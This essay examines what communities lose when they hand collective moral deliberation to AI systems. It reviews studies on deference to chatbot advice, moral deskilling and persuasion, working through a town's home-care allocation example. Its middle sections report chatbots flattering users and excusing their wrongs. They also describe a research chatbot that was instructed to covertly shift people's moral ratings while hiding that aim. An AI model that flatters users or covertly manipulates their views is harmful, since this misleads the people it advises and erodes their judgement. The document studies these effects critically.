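# Opportunity costs of delegating collective moral deliberation to AI systems

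## What is delegated, and what an opportunity cost is

In collective moral deliberation, people give and weigh reasons together about what they ought to do or permit as a group. It happens in town councils, juries, hospital ethics committees and citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot to hear evidence and make recommendations for the public. Since chatbots built on large language models (LLMs) came into general use at the end of 2022, people have begun to hand parts of this work to AI systems. Delegation ranges from asking a chatbot for advice to letting an AI system make the decision. The opportunity cost of delegating is what people would have gained by deliberating themselves.

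Suppose a town pays for daily home-care visits to forty elderly or disabled residents, and 110 households apply. The council needs a rule for choosing among them. It could give priority to the frailest, to those who have waited longest, or to those whose relatives are about to give up work, or it could hold a lottery among everyone above some threshold of frailty. Whichever rule it adopts, seventy households will go without and will want to know why.

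The residents disagree partly about facts, such as how many applicants live alone, or whether a daily visit keeps frail people out of hospital and for how long. Records and research can answer these questions at least roughly, and a system that answers them faster saves time without deciding anything. The residents also disagree about values, and more data will not settle those disagreements. One is over whether a long wait creates a claim that someone else's greater frailty does not cancel. Another is over whether a family that has coped without help has earned a place or shown that it can do without one.

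Questions of fact and questions of value are hard to separate, because a word like "need" can involve both. A clerk who asks a language model to rank the applications by need seems to be asking about facts, but the model can't rank them without adopting some meaning of "need". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes this problem for terms that have several valid readings, such as "hate speech" in content moderation or "qualified" in hiring. The town could settle a value question this way without anyone noticing that it had come up.

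### Four degrees of delegation

Advice is the lowest degree of delegation. On the night before the public meeting, a woman whose father has applied asks a chatbot whether the town may fairly put recent arrivals behind long-standing residents, and she takes what she learns to the meeting. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes questions that use the model as an "evaluator", which gives a verdict, from questions that use it as a "deliberator", which sets out considerations and leaves the verdict to the user. The woman uses the chatbot as an evaluator if she asks "Is it unfair to put newcomers last?" and as a deliberator if she asks "What would different people here say about putting newcomers last?"

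Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) use the term "belief offloading" for when people rely on an AI system to form and uphold their beliefs, which then affects how they behave. Some conversations in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, look like acute cases of this. Users ask questions such as "am I selfish" or "do I owe her", and one told the AI "you're better at the moral math". They accept the AI's verdict without examining it, then act on it by confronting relatives or cutting off contact.

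Under mediation, the residents still supply the views. Three hundred of them write down what they think, an AI mediator drafts a statement they might all accept, they criticise the draft, and the system revises it. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine has done much the same with groups in experiments. The residents can reject the result, but they no longer search for the common ground, which a patient chairperson or neighbours listening to one another would otherwise do.

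Many of the people with most at stake, such as housebound applicants and carers who work nights, cannot come to a meeting. Under representation, an AI agent states views, ranks proposals or votes on behalf of each absent person. The experimental platform Habermolt uses this arrangement. Absent residents take part in a sense, but they don't hear anyone else's reasons and so have no chance to change their minds.

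The last degree of delegation is handover, in which the council gives the system the applications and lets its ranking stand. Somebody still chose the system and wrote its instructions, but nobody deliberates about the households. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* reports an experiment with a small-scale version of handover. Participants had $10 to divide between themselves and another person, and could involve ChatGPT in the decision if they accepted a much longer session. About 35% did so, and they transferred significantly less money. The experiment was meant to test whether people use AI to ease the moral burden of such a choice. People who already meant to keep more may have been more likely to involve the AI, so the lower transfers alone do not show that involving it made anyone less generous. Still, groups may hand decisions over for reasons other than expecting better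 ones.

These degrees describe which part of the group's work the system does, but not how far people can still check that work. In *New open-access article*, a summary of the journal paper *From delegation to moral abdication*, the philosopher Mühlhoff (2026) classifies uses of language models both by how much judgement the user delegates and by how much epistemic control the user keeps. Epistemic control is, roughly, command of the knowledge behind the answer. Mühlhoff reads prompts as "delegation artifacts", records of how a user has divided the intellectual and moral labour with the system.

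A clerk who asks a model to put the 110 applications in date order delegates almost no judgement and can check the list in minutes. If the clerk instead pastes in the same files, asks which forty households deserve a place and signs the answer, nearly all the judgement has been delegated, though the interface may be the same. Mühlhoff therefore classifies prompts and workflows instead of sectors or products. The two case studies, on automated grading in schools and the termination of contracts in public administration, concern settings where the interface and the official description of the task hide how much judgement is delegated to the system. In the town, such a handover might well be called decision support.

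According to Mühlhoff, AI use is defensible only if the AI remains a tool. The user must keep control of the underlying knowledge, judge independently, and be able to justify the decision and answer for it. Otherwise, delegation threatens to become "moral abdication". This norm suits a single official better than a town, because members of a group seldom share control equally. Councillors may be able to defend a ranking that most residents can only take on trust. Whether the town has then abdicated depends on whose control counts, which cannot be determined by classifying individual prompts.

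### The artificial moral advisor

The idea of building an AI for moral advice is older than today's chatbots. In *The artificial moral advisor* (2018), Giubilini and Savulescu proposed a system based on a version of Roderick Firth's "ideal observer". In 1952, Firth had analysed moral claims in terms of how someone would react if they knew all the relevant facts, had no stake in the matter, felt no partial emotion and judged consistently. Giubilini and Savulescu keep the disinterest, dispassion and consistency, but drop Firth's absolutism, the view that the right answer does not depend on who is asking. Their advisor takes the user's own principles and values into account, so they call it "quasi-relativistic".

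A resident might tell such an advisor that need matters more than seniority, but also that the existing waiting list should stand. The advisor would presumably show where these conflict and let the resident revise one of them. A person is in narrow reflective equilibrium when their principles and their judgements about cases fit together, and in wide reflective equilibrium when both also fit the background theories and rival principles they have considered. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that the advisor would help people towards both. They think it would also enhance moral autonomy, because it would make up for the limits of human moral psychology and preserve what intuition and emotion do well without their prejudices.

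Their proposal is for an advisor to an individual. Because the advisor starts from each user's values, it may give different residents different advice, and the town still has to decide whose values the scheme should follow.

The chatbots that people consult also fall short of the design. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that held a moral conflict constant but varied how the story was told and how the model was asked to answer. These changes affected the verdict, and in many cases changed whether the narrator was blamed or exonerated. A consistent observer would not change its verdict for such reasons. Chatbots are also prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found it in 9% of conversations in which people sought guidance, including 25% of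 those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In a stress test on relationship guidance, however, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as the previous version.

### What a right answer can still cost

In economics, an opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that a choice gives up. Better training can reduce the harm of bad advice, such as inconsistent or flattering verdicts, but it would not remove this cost. Suppose the council hands its decision to an AI system, which returns overnight the same ranking the residents would have agreed on after six evening meetings. The advice is not bad, but the town goes without anything else the meetings would have produced.

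Let *q*<sub>AI</sub> be the value of the decision that the system reaches and *q*<sub>P</sub> the value of the one that people would have reached. Let *b* be the value of everything else their deliberation would have produced, and *c* the time and trouble it would have taken them. If running the system costs next to nothing, handing over the decision yields *q*<sub>AI</sub> and forgoes *q*<sub>P</sub> + *b* − *c*. The forgone amount is the opportunity cost, and the handover is worthwhile only if *q*<sub>AI</sub> exceeds it. When the two decisions are equally good, this means that *c* must exceed *b*. These quantities have no common unit, so the formula helps to keep track of them but cannot be used to calculate an answer. It does show why evidence that an AI system gives excellent moral answers cannot settle the matter alone, since that evidence concerns only *q*<sub>AI</sub>.

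The opportunity cost also depends on what the best alternative was. If the council would otherwise have left the ranking to one overworked official, the AI replaced no meetings, and *b* was already close to zero.

Five things might go into *b*:

- Practice. Residents who argue about the scheme exercise moral skill, the practised ability to notice what matters morally in a situation, weigh it, judge and act on the judgement. Without occasions for practice the skill may fade, or never form.
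- Understanding. People who have worked out a rule may grasp why it is right well enough to apply it to a household whose circumstances nobody foresaw.
- Acceptance of outcomes. The seventy households that miss out may put up with the result more readily if they had a hearing.
- Variety of views. A hundred people who consult their friends hear many answers, and a hundred people who consult one chatbot may hear much the same one.
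- Institutional competence. A council that has got through a bitter meeting has learned something about running the next one.

Variety might shrink through what AI systems leave out of their advice. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), for example, reports studies in which, according to the computer scientist David Wingate of Brigham Young University, AI systems encouraged users to discuss life's challenges with parents, teachers, friends and therapists but not with a pastor, rabbi or imam. That omission would hardly matter from one adviser among many, but it matters more when the same few systems advise a large part of the population.

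All five are hypotheses, and *b* could be negative. After a badly run meeting, neighbours can be angrier than they were before, and the loudest can learn that shouting works.

The benefits of delegation are better decisions, time saved and wider participation. An AI system can read all 110 files equally thoroughly and is not related to any of the applicants. Six two-hour meetings of eighty people take 960 hours, which the residents could spend on other things, including looking after the applicants. A mediator that works from written comments, or an agent that represents absent residents, may bring in carers who never attend council meetings. Advice and mediation might secure some of these gains while leaving most of *b* in place, so the degree of delegation may matter as much as the quality of the system.

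### Who asks AI for moral guidance

Religious people are more likely than others to take moral questions to AI, the psychologist DeSteno (2026) wrote in *People of faith are finding a new moral guide in AI*, a July opinion article for the Washington Post. The underlying paper, *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include DeSteno and Liane Young, reports two preregistered online studies of 348 and 347 Americans, balanced by sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Participants reported how often they pray and attend services, and how often they seek moral advice from an AI chatbot, on scales from "never" to "once a day or more". The two measures correlated at 0.31 in one study and 0.33 in the other, so religious practice accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how often people seek moral advice from AI.

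Most of that link arose because religious participants sought moral advice more often from everyone. This general habit accounted for 81% of the association in the earlier study and 66% in the later one. After adjustment for the habit, the direct link held in the later study, as DeSteno's article states, but was no longer statistically significant in the earlier one. Views of chatbots accounted for a smaller part of the association in both studies. Religious participants were more willing to see chatbots as moral authorities, and participants who saw them that way asked them for advice more often. Both studies used self-reports collected at a single point in time, and they show who asks more, not how many people ask. Religious use may nonetheless be growing. IBTimes UK's *Should You Confess Sins to AI?* (2026) reports a survey of 1,797 American Latter-day Saints that found rising acceptance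 of AI for personal ethical questions, despite warnings from church leaders.

Surveys of the general population cover personal guidance, which is broader than moral guidance. About half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). *Human Purpose in Peril*, an Elon University poll (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), found in May that 65% had used an LLM in the past week. Three months of growth can hardly explain that gap, so differences in wording or sampling probably account for much of it, and the share of adults who use chatbots is uncertain by ten points or more.

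The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of American adults use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, and that 53% of those ask it how to handle difficult situations with other people, which is about one adult in seven. British figures are broadly similar. In a Social Market Foundation poll of 2,000 adults, released in October 2026, 21% said they use chatbots for personal guidance, as did 42% of Generation Z (Christian Daily International, *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*). The Oxford Internet Institute's *Large language models in the UK* reports that 31% of regular LLM users in Britain turn to them for personal and emotional support, including help with decisions.

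The volume looks smaller in usage logs. Anthropic classified about 6% of a sample of Claude conversations from March and April 2026 as requests for personal guidance. Health, careers, relationships and money made up 76% of those, and the rest included ethics and spirituality, parenting, law and personal development. This breakdown understates the moral content, since a question about whether to forgive a brother would probably be classified under relationships.

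When people do ask for a judgement of right and wrong, they mostly want a verdict. Cheng and colleagues had a language model label tens of thousands of prompts from two public collections. In both, over 90% of the prompts about beliefs, which include moral judgements and readings of other people's motives, asked the AI to supply the answer. In one collection, such use was more common among men and among people under 34. The researchers also analysed about 140,000 messages donated by 52 regular users, and found that the share of prompts handing over a judgement or a decision rose steadily between late 2022 and August 2026. The donors ranked asking for considerations as their second most common use, but it came second to last in their logs. Fifty-two volunteers who already used chatbots for personal matters are weak evidence about the public, though the larger collections support the same conclusion.

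Nearly all of this is private advice. Van Green (2026) reports in Pew's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that only 8% of American adults have asked chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, and that most of them asked about candidates or issues.

It is also unclear how much human conversation the advice replaces. Zheng and colleagues conclude that religious people consult AI alongside their other sources. In the British poll, however, 54% of those who use AI for personal advice found it more helpful than family and friends, which would be a reason to stop asking them. In Anthropic's sample, 22% of people mentioned having looked for support elsewhere. The company notes that transcripts cannot show whom users would have asked if they had not asked Claude, and estimating the opportunity cost requires knowing this.

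## How AI advice changes people's moral judgements

The woman who asks a chatbot whether it is unfair to put newcomers last may weigh the considerations in its answer and reach her own view, or she may simply adopt its verdict. Her opinion at the meeting could be the same either way. But if she only adopted the verdict, she has not practised judging such a question, and she may struggle to defend her opinion when a neighbour disputes it. Philosophers use the term "moral deference" for adopting a moral belief because someone or something else asserts it, rather than because one sees the reasons for it. Experiments can measure how far people follow AI moral advice, and a few give clues about whether they are deferring.

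### What people think of the advice

When asked in the abstract, most people say they do not want moral advice from a machine. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* gives one reason, based on research by Myers and Everett (2025). People trust an AI adviser less when its advice is utilitarian, judging acts by their total benefits and harms, and they expect AI to give such advice.

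Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared GPT-4's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. They took twenty dilemmas from the column, all published after the model's release, and gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example of style. The raters were 100 online participants, 69 business students and a panel of 18 academics and clergy, and none of them knew who had written which reply. The raters found the two sources about equally useful. When they saw both replies side by side, they preferred GPT-4's in 57% of cases. The panel preferred it in 55.5%, but only eleven panel members made that comparison, which is too few to show a preference.

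In the main experiment, the researchers divided 642 people into three groups. The first group saw only the dilemmas and chose between a human expert and an AI such as ChatGPT as their adviser. They chose the human 72.6% of the time. The second group read both replies with the sources labelled and preferred the one by Appiah, the human expert, in 53.2% of cases. The third group read the replies without labels and preferred Appiah's in 46.3% of cases. The drop from 72.6% to 53.2% is hard to interpret because the first group said whom they would rather hear from, while the second said which reply was more useful. The drop from 53.2% to 46.3% is sounder evidence, since both groups answered the same question about the same texts. It shows that people favour AI advice somewhat less when it is labelled as AI.

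Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average", according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. Advice close to that average will strike most readers as sensible whether or not it is right, so lay readers' judgements of usefulness don't show that it is correct. Terwiesch told the magazine that he stopped reading the column after the experiment because he might as well ask ChatGPT. He is only one reader, but his is a small case of AI advice displacing a human source that it had only matched.

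### Following advice without weighing it

People can follow moral advice from AI even when their trust in it is low. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covers 6,896 participants in 12 countries. They trusted human advisers more than AI ones, yet they shifted their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when that advice appealed to duties and rules (deontological advice).

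In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) ran three experiments in Britain to find out why. They used everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point slider from the egoistic option to the altruistic one.

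In the first experiment, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some participants believed it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. Those who read egoistic advice gave answers about 13 points more egoistic than those who read altruistic advice. The supposed author made no significant difference, even though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI.

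The next experiment tested whether an adviser's track record changes its influence. Its 490 participants first judged a dilemma, then asked a chatbot called AdviceAI their own questions. It gave half of them helpful answers and the other half absurd ones, such as a recommendation to deal with idle teammates through daily interpretive dance. Everyone then saw competent advice on the original dilemma, either altruistic or egoistic, and judged the dilemma again. Participants rated the absurd version of AdviceAI about 70 points lower on a 100-point scale. But altruistic and egoistic advice led to judgements about 24 points apart among participants who had received helpful answers, and the gap was no smaller among those who had received absurd ones.

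So trust in the adviser did not explain why participants followed the advice. They might have found its reasons convincing or accepted the recommendation because nothing in it looked wrong. To separate these explanations, Landes and colleagues gave 663 people one of three versions of the egoistic advice. The first included sensible reasons, such as being able to put the extra $100 towards education. The second gave no reasons and restated the dilemma to match the first in length. The third gave absurd reasons, which involved things such as laptops becoming sentient and squirrels telling fortunes.

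The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the egoistic option. Sensible reasons did not move them significantly further. The absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way, though the researchers had not predicted this and treat it with caution. They conclude that people check each response for obvious faults and defer to it if they find none, a rule of thumb they call "seems good enough".

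If that is correct, the arguments in a chatbot's answer influence users' judgements less than they appear to, and a chatbot that always explains itself may not keep its users reasoning. Participants who got sensible reasons were more likely than those who got none to say that the advice had made them rethink, but their judgements had moved no further. People's own reports of having thought about an answer are therefore poor evidence that they did.

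However, participants who saw only the recommendation may still have been reasoning, because they could easily see for themselves why $300 is better than $200. The results also don't rule out a modest effect of reasons. The reported averages imply a shift of about 10 points with sensible reasons and 7 without, a difference too small for the experiment to distinguish from chance. The two later experiments used only dilemmas on which the advice had already shifted judgements in the first, so they probably overstate how far AI advice moves people in general. Participants made every judgement within minutes of seeing the advice, so the experiments didn't test whether the effect lasts.

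Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl found much the same with a different kind of dilemma. In *Justification optional* (2026), a preregistered experiment, 1,269 people read ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save others. They accepted the advice no more readily when it came with a justification, including when they believed it came from a human moral adviser. If people also take a friend's or a priest's verdict without weighing the reasons, then those who ask a chatbot instead give up less reasoning than it seems, and the opportunity cost is smaller.

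*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports substantial changes of judgement among people who read an LLM's case against their answer to a sacrificial dilemma. Earlier research found that people typically give other people's advice a weight of only 20% to 30% when revising their own judgements. But the 2026 experiment had no group that read counterarguments from a person, so it cannot show that the LLM was more persuasive than a person would have been.

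### When reasons do make a difference

One experiment seems to contradict all this. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's studies of the 1950s, in which people gave plainly wrong answers because everyone else in the room had done so. The 165 participants, in Russia, judged 18 dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. A control group judged them alone. Another group judged them in a video call with six actors, who all gave the same scripted answer. The other two groups heard what they believed was an autonomous AI system but was actually a set of recordings in a synthetic voice. One of these groups heard only an answer, while the other also heard a sentence or two of philosophical justification. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the scripted answers went against what most people in that culture consider right.

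People conformed to the AI that gave reasons about as much as they did to the human majority. They conformed less to the AI that gave only answers, by about 0.8 of a standard deviation, which psychologists count as a large difference. In interviews afterwards, people who had heard only answers called the system soulless or badly trained, while some who had heard reasons thought it knew more about morality than they did.

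Participants also wrote down each answer privately after saying it aloud. In the group with the actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, so much of that conformity was public only. In the group that heard the AI's reasons, only 2.6% differed. Venerina and colleagues infer that these participants had changed their minds. They had certainly felt less need to pretend, but people can sincerely give answers they haven't thought through.

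The groups were small, at about 41 people each. The paper also defines its main measure, conformity, in two ways without explaining how they are related. One is the share of answers that match the script, and the other is a distance from baseline answers derived from the control group. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain.

The conflict with the British results may be only apparent. People in both experiments may have asked only whether the advice was good enough to accept. Selling a laptop to the highest bidder is a respectable option, so a recommendation to do it would need no justification. A recommendation that most people find wrong would need one, though a sentence about the principle of double effect (the doctrine that an act's permissibility can depend on whether its harm is intended) might be enough. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If this explanation holds,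 an AI system's reasons influence people most when its verdict is most doubtful, which is also when people would gain most from examining those reasons.

### Chatbots built to persuade

Researchers have also given chatbots a moral agenda. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 270 people took part, using chatbots whose instructions contained either deontological or utilitarian principles. People who talked to the deontological chatbot became more deontological and less utilitarian than a control group, by about three quarters of a standard deviation in each case. The utilitarian chatbot made people more utilitarian by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but did not make them significantly less deontological.

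The main evidence on whether such changes last comes from Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23. Each rated eight minor wrongs from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The wrongs included a manager promoting an underperforming relative and a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler. After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same wrong again. In four of the eight rounds they discussed the wrong itself, and in the other four they discussed something neutral, such as whether cats are better than dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight wrongs again.

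The chatbot in the moral conversations was no ordinary adviser. Teng and colleagues had instructed it to shift the user's rating and to conceal that it was doing so. If the first rating was above 5, it was to argue for leniency, and if below 5, for severity. The average ratings moved as intended:

| Conversation | People | First rating | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for severity | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
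| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral topic | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The data show at most that the effect persisted over the two weeks. The abstract describes it as growing stronger, and the averages drifted further, but the change between the second rating and the last was not statistically significant in either direction.

Even persistence is open to doubt, because of regression to the mean. An unusually high or low rating is partly due to chance, such as a passing mood or a hasty reading, so the next rating of the same thing tends to be closer to the average even if nothing has happened in between. Here the chatbot pushed high first ratings down and low ones up, which is how they would have tended to move anyway. The flat line for the neutral conversations doesn't rule this out, because it averages high and low first ratings together, so any regression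 among them would largely cancel out.

Teng and colleagues reply to this in their supplement by splitting the neutral rounds into those with first ratings above 5 and those below. Immediately after the conversations, ratings had changed in the rounds where the chatbot argued for a different view, but not in the matching neutral rounds. This is good evidence of an immediate effect, although the result for leniency was only just significant. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings from the neutral rounds fell significantly, while those that the chatbot had already persuaded participants to lower did not. The researchers conclude that the persuasion lasted independently of regression to the mean.

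If ratings that nobody had argued over were falling too, then regression to the mean was at work by the second week, and the gap the chatbot had created was narrowing. The paper does not report the decisive comparison, which is between the whole change from first rating to last and the same change in the matching neutral rounds. An overall index of persuasion does remain higher for the moral conversations after two weeks, but the difference is only narrowly significant (*p* = 0.043, with two outliers removed), and the index too combines the high and low neutral ratings. Some of the effect may well have lasted, but how much is unknown.

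The neutral conversations are also a limited control because people who discussed cats did not spend those five minutes thinking about the teacher and the ruler. A talk with a friend, or a few minutes alone with the question, might also have moved their ratings towards the middle. The researchers suggest that AI persuasion may last longer than human influence, since earlier work found that conformity to other people's opinions fades within about three days. However, their experiment included no human persuader to compare with the AI.

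The researchers also infer that participants did not notice the manipulation, because they rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. This is indirect evidence, since someone can notice an attempt to persuade and still like the persuader. The chatbot's influence did not extend far beyond the targeted rating. Participants' views on how severely the wrongdoers should be punished showed no consistent change after two weeks.

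For the town, the experiment is mainly relevant to the influence of whoever writes a system's instructions. A council, or a company with a stake in the care contract, could set up an AI adviser to nudge residents towards one way of ranking the applicants, and five minutes with it might be enough to change some residents' minds. The experiment is much weaker evidence about how a general chatbot would affect residents if nobody had instructed it to persuade them.

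### Flattery and the will to make amends

General chatbots do have a bias of their own, sycophancy. The most thorough study of its effects is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. It examines what the researchers call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image, not just a factual claim. For example, if someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, it flatters them even though it contradicts what they wrote.

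The researchers tested 11 models in use in 2025 and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of 2,000 cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong in every case, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of them. Anthropic's stress test of Claude Opus 4.7 suggests that later models may flatter less.

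Three preregistered experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans then measured how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as the person in the wrong in one of the Reddit quarrels and read a reply that either backed or criticised them. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own past with either a flattering or a critical chatbot over eight turns. Those who had the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who had the critical one, and about half a point less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour. The effects in the imagined quarrels were roughly twice as large. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been flattered.

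These gaps need careful reading because the critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to the preprint of the same work (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The experiments therefore compared flattery with condemnation, and some of the difference could come from scolded users feeling more inclined to apologise than they otherwise would have. The published paper acknowledges that it had no neutral condition, and explains that readers often took neutral replies as tacit approval. That is a fair point about chatbots, but it leaves open how much harm flattery does compared with no advice or a tactful friend's advice.

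*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a preregistered test with 1,099 people, in which a single conversation with a flattering AI did not make them blame the other party more, or take that party's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral AI did. The test measured different outcomes from the Science paper, and people may well feel more in the right without blaming anyone else more. But the result counts against one explanation that Cheng and colleagues put forward, that flattery narrows people's attention to their own side of the quarrel. The paper also found that, over a longer period, people who had used the flattering AI reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions.

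The word "dependence" in the title of the Science paper also goes beyond what the experiments measured. Participants trusted the flattering chatbot more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions, which shows that they preferred it but not that they were unable to manage without it. The preference is well supported. When 500 people in the later work tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI without knowing which was which, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. A company that trains its models on users' approval therefore has a reason to keep them flattering.

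Warning people about sycophancy does not seem to reduce its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a follow-up from Stanford, 2,800 people discussed a dispute of their own with a flattering chatbot. They saw either no label, a note that the chatbot was not human, or a warning that it was sycophantic, with or without a list of the harms. The warnings changed how people saw the chatbot, but not how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Because all participants used the flattering chatbot, the experiment extends the earlier finding but does not replicate it. The results fit those of the British experiments, in which people rated an adviser lower but still followed its advice.

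*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) points out that human advisers also tend to side with whoever asks for advice, and compares human and AI advice in live conversation. Because it includes a human alternative, it comes closer than the other experiments to measuring an opportunity cost. Participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither the AI nor the human adviser changed what they did when money was at stake. Earlier work had given mixed results. In one experiment, advice to be dishonest made people more dishonest whether it came from a person or an AI, and in another, human advice made people behave more generously than AI advice did. Advice that shifts people's moral ratings may only sometimes change their behaviour.

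### Influence is not loss of ability

None of these experiments tested whether AI advice makes people worse at moral judgement. A change of mind doesn't show this, because people change their minds on the advice of friends, sermons and newspapers all their lives without becoming worse at it. A test would have to take the AI away, give people cases they had not seen before, and compare their judgements with those of people who had never had the advice. Teng and colleagues went back to their participants after two weeks, but with the same eight wrongs, so they could find out only whether the ratings had lasted. The people who recoiled from the fortune-telling squirrels evidently still had some judgement.

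AI advice could weaken people's ability to make moral judgements only through repeated use, because people who check the advice only for obvious faults miss a chance to practise each time. A twenty-minute experiment cannot detect this effect, and most evidence on how skills fade without practice comes from fields other than morality.

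## Whether moral skill declines when it is not used

Moral deskilling happens when people lose moral skill, or fail to acquire it, because technology has removed chances to practice it. The philosopher Shannon Vallor developed the idea between 2013 and 2016, before today's chatbots, using examples such as automated weapons and care robots. Her argument applies even if the machines make good decisions.

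### Vallor's argument from practice

*The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor 2013) starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues by habit. A child becomes honest by telling the truth, at first by copying an honest person. After years of practice, an honest adult can judge who should hear a hard truth, when, and how much of it. Aristotle called this judgement *phronesis*, or practical wisdom.

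Moral skill is only part of virtue. Someone with the skill knows how to act well, while a virtuous person also does so reliably and for the right reasons. A councillor might see exactly which household has the better claim and still favour a friend. But a well-meaning councillor who lacks the skill will often get things wrong, so nobody can have the virtue without it. The argument then runs as follows:

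1. Virtue requires moral skill.
2. People acquire moral skill only by practising repeatedly and learning from their mistakes.
3. They find occasions for practice in particular activities, such as commanding soldiers or nursing the sick.
4. Technology can take over those activities.
5. It can therefore leave people with less moral skill, and so with less virtue, however well the machines perform.

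Vallor applies this to a case in which robots, without anger, fear or a wish for revenge, judge better than soldiers when to use lethal force. Vallor agrees that any moral assessment would have to count the civilian lives saved, but holds that an army in which nobody could make such judgements would still have lost something. Many people regret the decline of handicrafts even where factories make equivalent goods, and Vallor thinks moral skill has far more value in itself than craft skill does. In the town example, this loss is part of *b*, the value of everything that deliberation produces besides the decision.

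The argument also casts doubt on the safeguard of keeping a person in charge who can overrule the system. According to Vallor, supervisors can judge a decision well only if they have made many similar decisions themselves, and the system now makes those decisions. Supervisors of weapons may also have only a fraction of a second to object, whereas councillors could take a week over a ranking. But a councillor who has approved the system's rankings for ten years, and has never weighed frailty against waiting time, may still not notice when a ranking is wrong.

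Vallor doubts that training could make up for lost practice. Textbooks do not give people practice, and a simulation may lack the seriousness of a real case. If so, an annual exercise with invented households would be a poor substitute for a meeting about real ones. But this is a guess about how people learn. Vallor offers no evidence for it, and pilots learn a good deal in simulators.

Deskilling is not inevitable. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, Vallor (2014) treats whether a given technology causes deskilling as an empirical question, and points out that computers freed many office workers from filing and copying to do more demanding work. She says that new technologies could also improve people's moral skills, but that market and cultural forces do not currently push technology in that direction. Deskilling can also happen without machines. Armies can train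 officers to follow decision trees instead of reasoning, and a council that already allocates care by a fixed points formula gives its members little practice for an AI system to take away.

The second step of the argument needs the most support. In *Rituals and Machines* (2019), the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong objects that Vallor says too little about how people acquire moral skill, and that different accounts call for different remedies. Wong takes three accounts from the philosopher Nancy Snow. On one account, people become virtuous as a by-product of trying to fill a role well, as a teacher learns fairness by marking essays. If robots became better carers than people, nobody would have a reason to take up the role, and the virtues of a carer would disappear. On another account, people train their moral skill deliberately, as chess players do. They could keep training after the machines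 arrived, but only by their own effort, and Wong thinks this account puts too much blame on individuals. Wong prefers a Confucian account, in which people learn by taking part in their community's shared rituals. On that view, the town might keep holding its public meetings even though it no longer needed them to produce a ranking.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

A councillor with thirty years' experience who starts delegating moral questions to AI could lose a skill that a twenty-year-old who has taken such questions to chatbots since school may never have formed. Charles Ess, who contributed to a collection of expert views from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, calls the failure to form a skill "no-skilling". In medicine, Ke and colleagues (2026) call it "never-skilling". *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that researchers should measure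 AI's effects on existing skills separately from its effects on skills still forming, because a result about one may not hold for the other.

The problems differ in how easily people can notice and repair them. The experienced councillor remembers being able to settle such questions and may recover the ability with some practice. The twenty-year-old has never had to produce a better answer than the chatbot's, so has nothing to compare it with and will go on thinking it is good enough if it looks that way at first.

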